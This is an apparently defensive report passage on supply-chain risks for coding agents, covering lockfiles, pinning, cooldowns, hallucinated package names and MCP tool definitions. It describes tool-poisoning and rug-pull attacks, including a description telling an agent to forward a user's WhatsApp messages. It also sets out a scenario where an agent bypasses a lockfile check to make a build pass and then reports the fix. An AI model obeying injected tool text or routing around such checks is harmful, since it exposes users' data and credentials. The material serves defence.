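The `--verify` command detects the substitution, and GitHub recommends running it automatically on proposed changes. If the team makes the check compulsory, a pull request with a mismatched hash can't be merged. But the check doesn't stop other workflows from running on that pull request, and in re_taro_'s test those workflows used the older commit. The check is therefore best suited to keeping a bad lockfile off the main branch, and does little to protect a job that has access to secrets when the pull request opens.

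An attacker could also leave the lockfile alone and add a new workflow that isn't in it. GitHub would then resolve that workflow's tags as it did before lockfiles. The same thing can happen by accident when a team adopts lockfiles one workflow at a time, since someone may assume the whole repository is locked. The "Require lockfile" policy is meant to address this.

### Reusable workflows and composite actions

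A workflow can call a complete workflow in another repository (a "reusable workflow" in GitHub's terms), but the lockfile does not pin that call. The developer songmu (2026) explains in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* ("lockfile support in GitHub Actions") that a call at `@v1.2.3` still follows the tag, so a team that wants to pin it still has to write the commit hash in the workflow. The called workflow can have its own lockfile for the actions it uses. If it has neither a lockfile nor hash pins, the caller can't lock those actions.

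Composite action authors can't supply a lockfile, but the user's lockfile covers the actions inside. If authors pin those inner actions by hash, they have to publish a new release whenever one changes, and users must wait for it. If they use tags, users with a lockfile control the versions, but everyone else is exposed to moved tags, and organisations that enforce hash pinning can't run the action. For now, the advice to authors is to keep pinning by hash. Songmu considers tags a strong option too, but thinks switching right away may not be realistic.

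### Programs that a locked action downloads

A lockfile, like a hash pin, is not evidence that code is safe. Even a harmless commit may contain an instruction to download something else.

Palo Alto Networks' *Unpinnable Actions* describes two actions that download other code when they run. The first is a composite action that installs an npm package, number-to-text, without specifying its version. An attacker who took over the package could run code in every workflow that used the action, including those that had pinned it by hash. The second is a JavaScript action that downloads jQuery, a common web library, without checking that the file is the one the action's author intended. In both cases, the downloaded code can change without changing the action's hash, because the instruction to download it stays the same.

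BoostSecurity sees no easy remedy, because the risk comes from the action's design. Users can at least look for these downloads with *pinprick*, a tool for auditing pinned actions. It searches an action's source code for commands that fetch files without a version, and covers shell scripts, JavaScript, Python and the files that define container images. It can find downloads that are visible in the action's own code, but it can't examine a program that the action will install later, whose version isn't yet known.

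GitHub's roadmap also includes a firewall for its runners, which would let an organisation list the addresses that a job may contact. The firewall would block downloads from unlisted servers, but it would not pin versions, because a job that needs npm must be able to reach the npm registry, where new releases are available at the same address as old ones.

#### The triage agent with a lockfile

If the team adds the triage workflow to a lockfile, the agent action and any actions inside it stay at the recorded commits. The next run uses the same action code as the last one, even if somebody moves the `v1` tag.

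The lockfile has no entry for the command-line program because an ordinary command installs it at the start of each job. The lock does stop the action's owner from selecting another version of the program. But the program's publisher can still change what the job gets if the action installs the latest release, as OpenAI's does when the version setting is blank.

To close the gap, the team has to specify an exact version in the action's settings, such as `1.4.2`, instead of "latest". This is a weaker assurance than a hash because the team relies on the registry and the publisher not to change the file behind that version number. The program may also have dependencies with loose version requirements. If the installer picks their newest versions each time, the dependency code can change even when the main program's version is fixed. To prevent this, the team would have to install from a package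 lockfile, or build a container image that already contains everything and refer to the image by hash.

Van Kemenade ran into a small version of this problem while setting up the lockfile check. The job has to install the `gh actions-lock` extension before it can verify anything, and the lockfile doesn't cover the install command either. Van Kemenade pinned the extension to version 0.4.1 in that command and noted that somebody would have to update the number by hand or find a way to automate it.

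## When should a pin be updated?

A pin keeps out every later version of a component, including malicious versions and security fixes. In March 2026, recent commit pins kept malicious code from Trivy's users, but some older pins had also kept out a fix that would have helped.

A version with no known flaws when a team pins it may still contain unpublished ones. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first vulnerable release of an npm package and the publication of the vulnerability. Once a flaw is published, attackers can read about it too, and staying on the old version becomes much riskier.

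### The case against pinning

*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) argues that pinning direct dependencies adds maintenance work and, in large projects, even increases exposure to malicious updates. JavaScript projects usually let each direct dependency float, which means they specify a range, such as "1.2.0 or any later 1.x version", and npm installs the newest version in that range.

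The study reconstructed the dependencies that 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub would each have received on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. It did this once with each project's own version ranges and once with every direct dependency pinned to an exact version.

| Average per project | Own ranges | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies, direct and transitive | 432.35 | 427.83 |
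| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 |
| Dependencies with known vulnerabilities | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

Pinning removed only 1% of the floating dependencies and increased the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27%. It removed so few floating dependencies because most dependencies are transitive, and other people set their version ranges. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

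The effect also depended on the project's size. In the study's regression model, pinning changes the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies by about −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of packages in the dependency graph. This means about 17% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 50 packages, but about 13% more for one with 2,000. The benefit disappears at 498 packages, a size that 26% of the GitHub projects reached.

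The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. Suppose a project and its logging package use the same parser. The project accepts any 1.x version from 1.2.0 and the logging package any from 1.3.0, so npm can install one copy, say 1.4.0, for both. If the project pins the parser to 1.2.0, npm has to install a second copy for the logging package. Each copy brings its own dependencies, with their own version ranges.

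The simulation pinned each dependency to the lowest version the project allowed and assumed that nobody updated the pins for a year. Both choices make pinning look worse, so a team that updates its pins regularly would have fewer vulnerable and outdated dependencies than in the simulation.

#### What a lockfile changes

He et al. advise application developers to commit a lockfile, as 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. A lockfile prevents a malicious release from entering through a version range deep in the dependency graph. That resolves the problem with large graphs, but not the work of updating, because the whole graph ages until somebody updates it. Generating a new lockfile from the same ranges can also bring in many new versions at once, which makes careful review difficult.

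The paper's warning still applies to the triage agent's command-line program, because the program's dependencies may change even if the team has pinned the program itself. The pinned version can also become outdated without anyone noticing if no update bot reads the setting that specifies it.

He et al. acknowledge that the whole debate depends on the assumption that malicious updates go undetected for a long time. For their second simulation, they cite a 2020 study that found a mean of 209 days. If most malicious updates are detected and removed within hours, a team can avoid them by waiting a little before it updates a pin.

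### Cooldowns

A cooldown is a set waiting time between a version's release and its adoption. Renovate has had one since 2019, originally because npm let authors withdraw a package within 72 hours and a withdrawn version could break a build. GitHub added an optional cooldown to Dependabot in July 2025 as a defence against supply chain attacks. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had adopted Dependabot's cooldown by the end of April 2026. Seven days was the most common setting.

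Since July 14, 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before opening a routine version update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Teams can change the length of this cooldown or turn it off. Security updates, which replace a version with a known vulnerability, open immediately.

Dependabot's cooldown delays a pull request, but it doesn't stop a person or a job from installing a new version directly. The triage agent's local MCP server starts from "latest" on every run and never goes through Dependabot. To delay that installation, the team would need a setting in the package manager. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists such settings for npm, pip and many other package managers, which use at least fourteen different names for them.

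For GitHub Actions, Nesbitt points out that Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the commit behind its tag instead of the date of the release, so a release published yesterday from a commit made 100 days ago passes a seven-day cooldown. Commit dates are also easy to forge. The Trivy attackers forged theirs, and a cooldown that relied on those dates would have treated the malicious commits as old.

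As songmu notes, waiting times can also add up. If the author of a composite action pins its inner actions by hash and waits a week before updating them, and the action's users wait another week, an inner update takes at least two weeks to reach those users.

### How long do malicious releases last?

Attackers published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other popular npm packages in September 2025, and npm removed them after about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that in March 2026, malicious versions of axios, a package for making web requests, were discovered within about three hours. Nesbitt cites a review by William Woodruff, an early advocate of cooldowns, in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

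daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* looks at 21 well-known incidents and concludes that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11 of them, reduced the exposure in two and made no difference in eight. The author says it is not a controlled study, and the 11 are probably too many. They include the attacks on tj-actions, reviewdog and trivy-action, in which workflows that followed a moved tag got the malicious code whatever cooldown the team had set for updates. Another of the 11, an attack on a dependency of PyTorch, lasted about five days, so Dependabot's three-day default would not have been long enough.

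Reviews of famous incidents also over-represent attacks that somebody noticed. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a credential-stealing package that had 37,100 downloads and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, longer than any practical cooldown. GitHub says a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

### A malicious release and an urgent fix

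Suppose the triage team depends on a package whose publisher loses control of its account. An attacker releases a malicious version at 09:00 on a Monday, and the registry removes it 20 hours later. Some months later, the real publisher releases an urgent security fix, also at 09:00 on a Monday, and attackers start exploiting the flaw two days after that. The table assumes that the team needs one hour to adopt an update once its policy allows, and that a monthly review covers all updates, including security fixes.

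| Policy | Malicious release | Fix with a security advisory | Fix without an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate updates | Team uses it for 19 hours | Adopted after 1 hour | Adopted after 1 hour |
| Three-day cooldown | Team never adopts it | Adopted after 1 hour, because it skips the wait | Adopted after 73 hours, 25 of them under attack |
| Review every 30 days | About a 3% chance that the review falls within the 20 hours | Exposed to attack for about 13 days on average, 28 at most | Same as with an advisory |

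The monthly review keeps out the malicious release almost as well as the cooldown does, but it delays the urgent fix much longer. The team could keep the monthly review for routine updates, accept only versions at least three days old, and handle security fixes separately. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* similarly recommends grouping routine updates and making them less often while keeping security fixes fast.

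Fixes released without an advisory remain a problem because the bot handles them like any other new version. Willison recommends monitoring dependencies' release notes as well as advisories, but few teams could do that for several hundred transitive packages.

### Does somebody else have to go first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that people with a cooldown use everyone else as unpaid testers, and that cooldowns can't work as a rule for the whole ecosystem. The Scientific Python development guide shares part of this concern and recommends balance, because if everybody waited, people might just discover attacks later.

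Automated scanners can examine a release as soon as it appears, without anyone installing it in a real project. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms, few enough for the registry's staff to check by hand. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) needs about 34 seconds per package, so three days is ample time for a scan.

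Even a prompt scan can miss an attack. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* also reports 219 malicious packages that were still available on PyPI, so earlier checks had missed them. They had been downloaded 39,420 times in three months. StepSecurity discovered the tj-actions attack because a workflow had already run the malicious code. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% of the malicious packages acted during installation, but Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt by delaying their code until the cooldown has passed.

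For now, many users still install new releases without waiting. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. The objection that cooldowns rely on other users installing first would become stronger if nearly everyone adopted them and scanners did not improve.

Hao He and colleagues simulated what would happen if the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen npm packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. This reduced the average spread of a malicious update by 30%, or by 76% if npm let those packages pass their whole set of pins on to their users. The simulation assumes that the maintainers review updates immediately and recognise every malicious one, so the real reductions would be smaller.

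### More vulnerabilities to fix

The risk of waiting also depends on how many urgent fixes there are. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been disclosed that year. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google's researchers found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery.

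Attackers have exploited only about 1% of the vulnerabilities discovered with AI, according to research by the security company VulnCheck reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). Most fixes are therefore less urgent than one might expect from the totals, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities is still rising. Google counted 141 between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a fixed version with the old one and work out how to exploit the flaw. If so, the two-day grace period in the example could shrink, making a monthly review of security fixes harder to justify.

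More advisories also mean more updates that skip the cooldown. A team could skip the cooldown only for updates that fix vulnerabilities attackers are known to exploit, or ones that affect an exposed part of its system. But known exploitation is a late signal, since somebody has to be attacked first.

### When a bot proposes and an agent merges

When an update's pull request sits unread for a week, the delay acts as an unplanned cooldown, which automatic merging removes. Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier study of Dependabot in which 56.2% of the configured update checks were daily and third-party tools automatically merged 8.17% of the bot's pull requests. In a project that checks daily and merges automatically, the configured cooldown may be the only delay left.

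New code can also run before anyone merges it, as happened when Renovate proposed the malicious trivy-action commit. GitHub runs workflows on Dependabot's pull requests with restricted permissions, which songmu recommends to protect a project's secrets. If a coding agent opens the same update from a maintainer's account, the workflows may run without those restrictions.

Coding agents also make worse version choices than people, according to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026). They selected versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1.6% for humans. Fixing the agents' choices required a new major version 36.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for humans' choices, and a new major version may break existing code. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that addresses this by stopping an agent from adding an outdated version to a project's list of dependencies.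 The tool checks for the latest release, so on release day it would push the agent towards a version that a cooldown would exclude. A team using both would need to define "latest" as the newest version that has passed the cooldown.

If an agent reviews the update as well, its approval is weak evidence that the code is safe. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of updates to agents' tools. One setup rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates on average when the code was readable, but disguised code could still get through. An agent reviewer can therefore usefully reject or postpone an update, but it shouldn't be able to shorten the cooldown or edit the file that sets it.

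## What if the agent chooses the package name?

A pin protects a package choice that someone has already made, but a coding agent often chooses packages during the run. It hits an error, concludes that a package is missing, and installs one under a name it has read somewhere or guessed. No existing pin covers that name, and adding one afterwards doesn't help if the package is an attacker's.

### One name in two registries

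Before coding agents existed, build tools were already installing wrong packages that had familiar names. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described how to run code inside large companies through an attack called dependency confusion. Many companies write packages for internal use, keep them in a private registry and refer to them by name alone. *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, a post from Packagist, the main PHP registry, explains that an attacker could publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public registry, and the company's tools would install that one.

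Suppose a company keeps version 1.4.0 of `invoice-tools` in its private registry and gives pip, Python's package installer, that registry's address with `--extra-index-url`. As Willison (2021) points out, pip then checks both the private registry and PyPI, the public one, and installs the highest version. If a stranger uploads `invoice-tools` 50.0.0 to PyPI, pip installs the stranger's package.

Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports 35 affected companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Netflix, Tesla and Uber. Birsan earned $130,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws.

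On npm, a company can avoid the problem by publishing under a scope, a prefix such as `@company/` under which only that company can register names. For pip, *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the attack catalogue of the open-source foundation CNCF, gives `--index-url` as the fix. This option names a single registry, which must also supply the public packages, so the company needs a private mirror, its own server that passes on copies of them. According to CNCF, organisations made such repairs one repository or one build at a time, which makes it easy to miss some.

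Pinning the version number offers limited protection, because the attacker can also upload a package numbered 1.4.0. A hash in a lockfile distinguishes the two files, and the installation stops if the wrong one arrives. But if a developer generates the lockfile while pip is searching both registries, it may record the hash of the attacker's file.

### Names that models invent

To exploit dependency confusion, an attacker needs to know a company's internal package names. But a language model may write code that needs a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register that name and wait for somebody to install it. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, credits the developer Seth Larson with coining the word "slopsquatting" for this.

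An early test suggested that people would install such packages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison recounts how the researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noticed that they repeatedly recommended `huggingface-cli`, although the correct name was `huggingface[cli]`. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

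Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *We Have a Package for You!*. They gave 16 models questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The researchers collected package names from install commands and by asking each model which packages its code and the original task required. They didn't rely on import statements, because these name modules, whose names may differ from those of their packages. They then compared the collected names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm on January 10, 2024.

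In one study, 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names that models generated did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. These models are long out of date, but the study also found that many of the errors were repeatable. When researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced a nonexistent name, ten times each, the same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore find the persistent names by asking models the same common questions that other users ask.

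#### Newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. This is about the same rate as for commercial models in 2024, but DeepSeek, the only open model tested, no longer did worse than the others. Earlier versions of the paper reported 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import names as nonexistent packages. The November 2026 version checked every name against the live registries.

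Between 2.2 and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name, depending on the model. At those rates, a team that makes 100 independent requests like those in the study has about an 89 to 97% chance of getting at least one invented name. These figures are for models answering from memory, since Churilov did not test agents that can look things up.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of four AI companies. Attackers can't register some of these names, because four belong to an npm scope that outsiders can't use and PyPI blocks others.

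Churilov also found that, about six months later, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. One of those packages contained malware and npm removed it, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly one request in 3,000 would produce a name that somebody registers within six months. The estimate treats all invented names as equally common, but a sensible attacker would choose the most frequent ones.

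Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake during those months, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, or about 1% of each group. With groups this small, only a large effect would have been detectable, and few people may have seen the list.

### Does looking the name up help?

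Park tested coding agents on the ten tasks, out of 100, where models had invented the most packages. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex made roughly half as many errors as the models alone. Cursor, a code editor with an agent, made even fewer when Park connected it to MCP servers for searching the web and reading current documentation. It still made some, such as using the name of an npm plugin in Python. Ten hard tasks with models from early 2025 give only a rough indication of how today's agents perform.

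*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The eight models it tested, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%. Three methods that change how a model picks its next word raised the rate.

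An agent that can search may still answer from memory. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related mistake, in which a user asks an agent to download a GitHub project without naming its owner and the agent supplies the wrong one. Models answering from memory named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for well-known projects from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for popular projects created in 2025.

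The researchers then tried three models in Cursor's command-line agent, mostly on recent projects:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The agent skipped the search about a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never searched when the user told it to clone the project, but usually did when asked to print the clone command. A team therefore can't assume a search tool will protect it unless something outside the model forces the check. Searching also failed for one project that shared its name with another. Even when the user phrased the request as a question, which generally worked best, the agents got that project's owner wrong about half the time.

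Checking only that the package exists is weaker still. Spracklen and colleagues had warned that an attacker may already have registered the name. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while the PDF tool is `tabula-py`. Installing `tabula` does no obvious harm, but the example shows that a package can be many years old and still be the wrong one. Churilov's rates exclude such mistakes because the packages exist.

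### Invented names in written instructions

An agent can also read an invented package name in a file written by someone else's model. In October 2025, a commit to a public repository added 47 model-written skills. Two of them included instructions to run `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, reports that the name had spread to 237 repositories by January 14, 2026, mostly through copies of the original. Eriksen registered the name that day, before an attacker could.

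The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and security scanners, and then one to four a day. Eriksen thinks agents following the skills made the later downloads, which is plausible, but download counts don't distinguish agents from people. The copying also creates a problem for any agent that does search, because a name in 237 repositories looks well established.

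People make the same mistake in ordinary documentation. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the official instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that they called for a package nobody had published.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports a larger test from August 2026. Researchers collected the `llms.txt` files that websites publish for AI agents from 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 organisations and large technology companies. On 120 sites, the files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous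 Research's Hermes.

This is good evidence that the route works inside real companies, and Churilov's malicious npm package shows that malware has appeared under an invented name. Neither case shows an attacker reaching a victim this way. Park cites the malicious PyPI package ccxt-mexc-futures as a real incident. But its name would also attract people looking for an add-on to ccxt, a cryptocurrency trading library, so a model may not have been involved.

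### Servers, skills and names that change hands

A local MCP server often comes from npm or PyPI, so its name carries the same risks as any other package name. Attackers also imitate the names of AI tools. One npm malware campaign included three packages that posed as Claude Code and one aimed at users of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant. Names that models invent are often lookalikes too. Of the 104 invented names that all five of Churilov's models produced, 54 were a single edit away from the name of a registered package, close enough for a reviewer to miss the difference.

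Skills have less protection where a marketplace gives an unclaimed name to the first person who requests it. Spira and colleagues asked AI assistants to install popular skills by name and found that, for some combinations of skill and model, every request led to a nonexistent skill. When they placed test skills under such names, OpenClaw and two similar assistants fetched them in at least 80% of trials. Once fetched, a skill's text can direct the agent as well as supply code, and pinning does not remove this danger.

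Package registries reserve some names. After Churilov sent PyPI the original list, its security team replied that existing rules left 41 of the more than 100 names open to registration. When npm removes a malicious package, it puts a placeholder there so that nobody else can register the name. But Churilov found that models still suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI.

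A name that is right when the team chooses it can also lead to somebody else later, because its owner may rename a project, delete an account or let a web domain expire. GitHub's lockfile guards against reused repository names, but a hosted MCP server may have no comparable protection, because the agent identifies it by its web address. If the operator's domain expires, its next owner could receive the agent's requests and any credentials sent with them.

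### An agent fixes a failing build

Suppose a build fails because the code imports a module for reading PDF files and the package that contains it is missing. The team asks an agent to fix the build. On Monday the agent guesses a package name, adds it to the project's dependencies and runs the installer. Nobody has registered the name, so the installation fails, but the agent leaves its edit in place. On Tuesday an attacker registers the name and publishes a package that contains a working PDF module and malicious code. On Wednesday the agent tries again. Unless another defence blocks the package, the installation succeeds, the build passes and the agent reports that it has fixed the problem.

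| Defence | Monday: name unregistered | Wednesday: attacker owns the name |
|---|---|---|
| Install only from the lockfile | Stops, because the lockfile has no such package | Stops, unless the agent can update the lockfile |
| Allowlist of package names | Stops | Stops |
| Private mirror that copies any public package on request | Stops, because there is nothing to copy | Installs the malicious package |
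| Private mirror with approved packages only | Stops | Stops |
| Human approval before installation | Reviewer finds no such package | Depends on what the reviewer checks |

The lockfile rule is the easiest for an agent to undo by accident. The command `npm ci` stops if the lockfile doesn't match the dependency list. The usual remedy is `npm install`, which updates the lockfile, and an agent told to make the build pass has good reason to run it. On Wednesday that would write the attacker's package and its hash into the lockfile, and later runs would install it. The agent could also bypass the lockfile with `npx`, which can download and run a package that the project doesn't list. To enforce the rule, the team has to prevent the job from changing the lockfile and from using the registry for anything except installing what the lockfile lists. The agent then has to ask for any new package, even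 one the project needs.

An allowlist works better against invented names because it blocks them whether or not somebody has registered them. The list has to include transitive dependencies, which the team can take from its existing lockfile. The team also has to enforce it in the mirror or the network settings, since a list in the agent's prompt works only if the model follows it. A script that adds any name it finds on PyPI to the list would let in invented names that somebody has registered.

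A team that approves a package name still relies on whoever can publish under it. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports a weakness in npm's publishing system that affected packages with 10 million downloads. An allowlist of names would not have blocked a malicious release of one of those packages, so the team still needs fixed versions and hashes.

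Private mirrors differ mainly in how packages get into them. A mirror that copies whatever the agent requests can prevent dependency confusion if the team reserves its internal names, but it still passes requests for invented names to the public registry. A cooldown on the mirror would block the day-old package in the example, but not one registered a month earlier. Attackers can register names that far ahead because models repeatedly invent the same ones.

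A person has to approve a new package before the agent first installs it. If the reviewer first sees the name in a pull request, the agent has probably already installed the package, with whatever credentials the job held. npx shows a prompt at the right time, before it downloads a package, but Eriksen expects agents and most people to accept it without looking. With an allowlist, reviewers only have to approve the few names that are new.

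For those, the reviewer should start from the project that produces the PDF module rather than the agent's suggestion, since the attacker's package exists and may look legitimate by Wednesday. The reviewer can then read the project's own installation instructions and check that they link to the package on the registry. In the example, the package found this way has a different name from the agent's guess, and the team can add it to the lockfile.

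## Can a tool's description be pinned?

Choosing the right package settles where an agent's tool comes from, but the agent learns what the tool does from a description that the MCP server sends at runtime. A team can pin this description by storing a hash of the version it approved. The hash can be used to detect changes to the description, but not to the code behind it.

### What the server sends

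When the triage agent starts, its client (the program that connects the model to its tools) sends each MCP server a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with a definition of each tool. The Model Context Protocol's schema reference requires each definition to include a name and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. A definition can also include a plain-language description, a display title, and hints, such as whether the tool only reads data.

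The client adds tool descriptions to the model's context, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call. A malicious description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" on April 1, 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that the code editor Cursor and several other products were susceptible.

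A tool definition has no field for a version, a hash or a signature. The server can report its own name and version, but the protocol does not verify them, and the schema reference advises clients not to rely on them for security decisions. The protocol's public registry doesn't help pin a definition either. In August 2026, Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) collected all 72,606 version records for the registry's 21,643 servers, and none contained a tool definition.

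### A new description after approval

Many clients ask the user to approve a tool and save the answer. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, explains that clients often attach this approval to the tool's name. If the server later sends a different description under the same name, the client doesn't ask the user again. Security researchers call such a change a "rug pull".

The security vendor PolicyLayer describes an April 2025 experiment in which Invariant Labs changed a tool's description between launches. A test server first offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. When the client launched the server again, the tool's new description contained instructions for the agent to forward the user's WhatsApp messages through another server. Pinning the server's package does not prevent such a change, because one program can contain both descriptions and switch between them.

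The current version of the protocol dates from July 28, 2026. Servers may offer notices when their tool list changes, but clients receive only the kinds they request, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). These notices help honest servers keep clients up to date, but a malicious server can choose not to send them.

The July version also requires each tool list to include `ttlMs`, the length of time the client may reuse its copy. As jkelly-dev1 points out in *hardened-mcp-server*, a client that always accepts the server's value lets the server decide how long a change goes unnoticed. The client can avoid this by setting its own shorter limit.

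Two other changes make pinning easier. Tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next, and servers should send the tools in a consistent order. But the protocol still has no pinning feature. A proposal to add one, SEP-1766, was open on May 1, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and the July list of changes does not include it. For now, either the client or a proxy between the client and the server has to do the pinning.

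### Pinning a definition step by step

Suppose the triage agent's hosted documentation server offers a tool called `search_docs`. The team could pin its definition as follows:

1. **Put the definition in a standard form.** The same JSON data can have its keys in a different order or extra spaces between them, which would change the hash. *SPEC Tool Signing v1* uses a published standard, RFC 8785, that sorts the keys and removes the spaces.
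2. **Hash the result.** Any change to the text now produces a different hash.
3. **Store the hash when somebody approves the tool.** According to PyPI's *mcpseal* page, that tool writes the hashes to a file called `.mcp-lock.json`, which the team commits to its repository.
4. **Compare on each connection.** The client or proxy requests the tool list, repeats the first two steps and looks up the stored hash.
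5. **Block the tool or ask again if the hashes differ.** The reviewer should see the old and new definitions side by side, because the hashes alone don't show what changed.

At approval, the standard form of the definition might look like this:

```json
{"description":"Search the product documentation.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"query":{"type":"string"}},"required":["query"],"type":"object"},"name":"search_docs"}
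```

Two weeks later, the operator adds a sentence to the description. The hashes here are invented and shortened.

| | Description | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| At approval | Search the product documentation. | `4be19c...` |
| Two weeks later | Search the product documentation. Returns at most 20 results. | `d07a52...` |

The new sentence is harmless and probably useful to the model. But a malicious sentence would also have changed the hash, so somebody has to read the new text.

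The triage agent runs unattended, so nobody can answer a prompt. After a mismatch, the job should either stop or continue without `search_docs`. A team member can then review the new description and update the stored hash in a pull request, so the change appears in the team's repository.

#### What to include in the hash

A hash of the description alone misses changes to the arguments. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. A team's rules about safe commands may not hold in a different shell.

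An early scanner, MCP-Scan, pinned only a tool's description. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presented it as protection against rug pulls, among other attacks, but version 0.4.2 gave no warning when Ameur and colleagues tested it with a tool whose arguments had changed. The scanner's developers later removed the pinning feature.

Hashing the whole definition as the server sends it is therefore safer. The stored hash should also be tied to a particular server address or launch command. If the client looks up the hash by the server's self-reported name, another server can use the same name, copy the definition and inherit the approval.

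### Do clients ask again?

On September 30, 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined how eight MCP products handle a tool whose input schema has become more permissive. They ran four of the products against a test server that changed its `read_file` tool mid-session. The tool's name and description stayed the same, but the new definition dropped a restriction and added an argument for a web address.

None of the six products whose behaviour could be determined asked the user to approve a tool again after its definition changed. The protocol's TypeScript and Python libraries passed on a call that only the new definition allowed. Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications, did the same by default, although it has an optional check that reports any change. VS Code identifies tools by name, according to its source code, so an approval remains valid after the definition changes. The result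 for Claude Code comes only from its documentation, and the documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor did not establish whether they ask for approval again.

The library results don't show what every application does, because a developer can add a check on top of the library. The test also did not change the tool's description. But where a client remembers approvals by tool name, as VS Code does, a new description would not trigger a new approval prompt either.

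### False alarms and new tools

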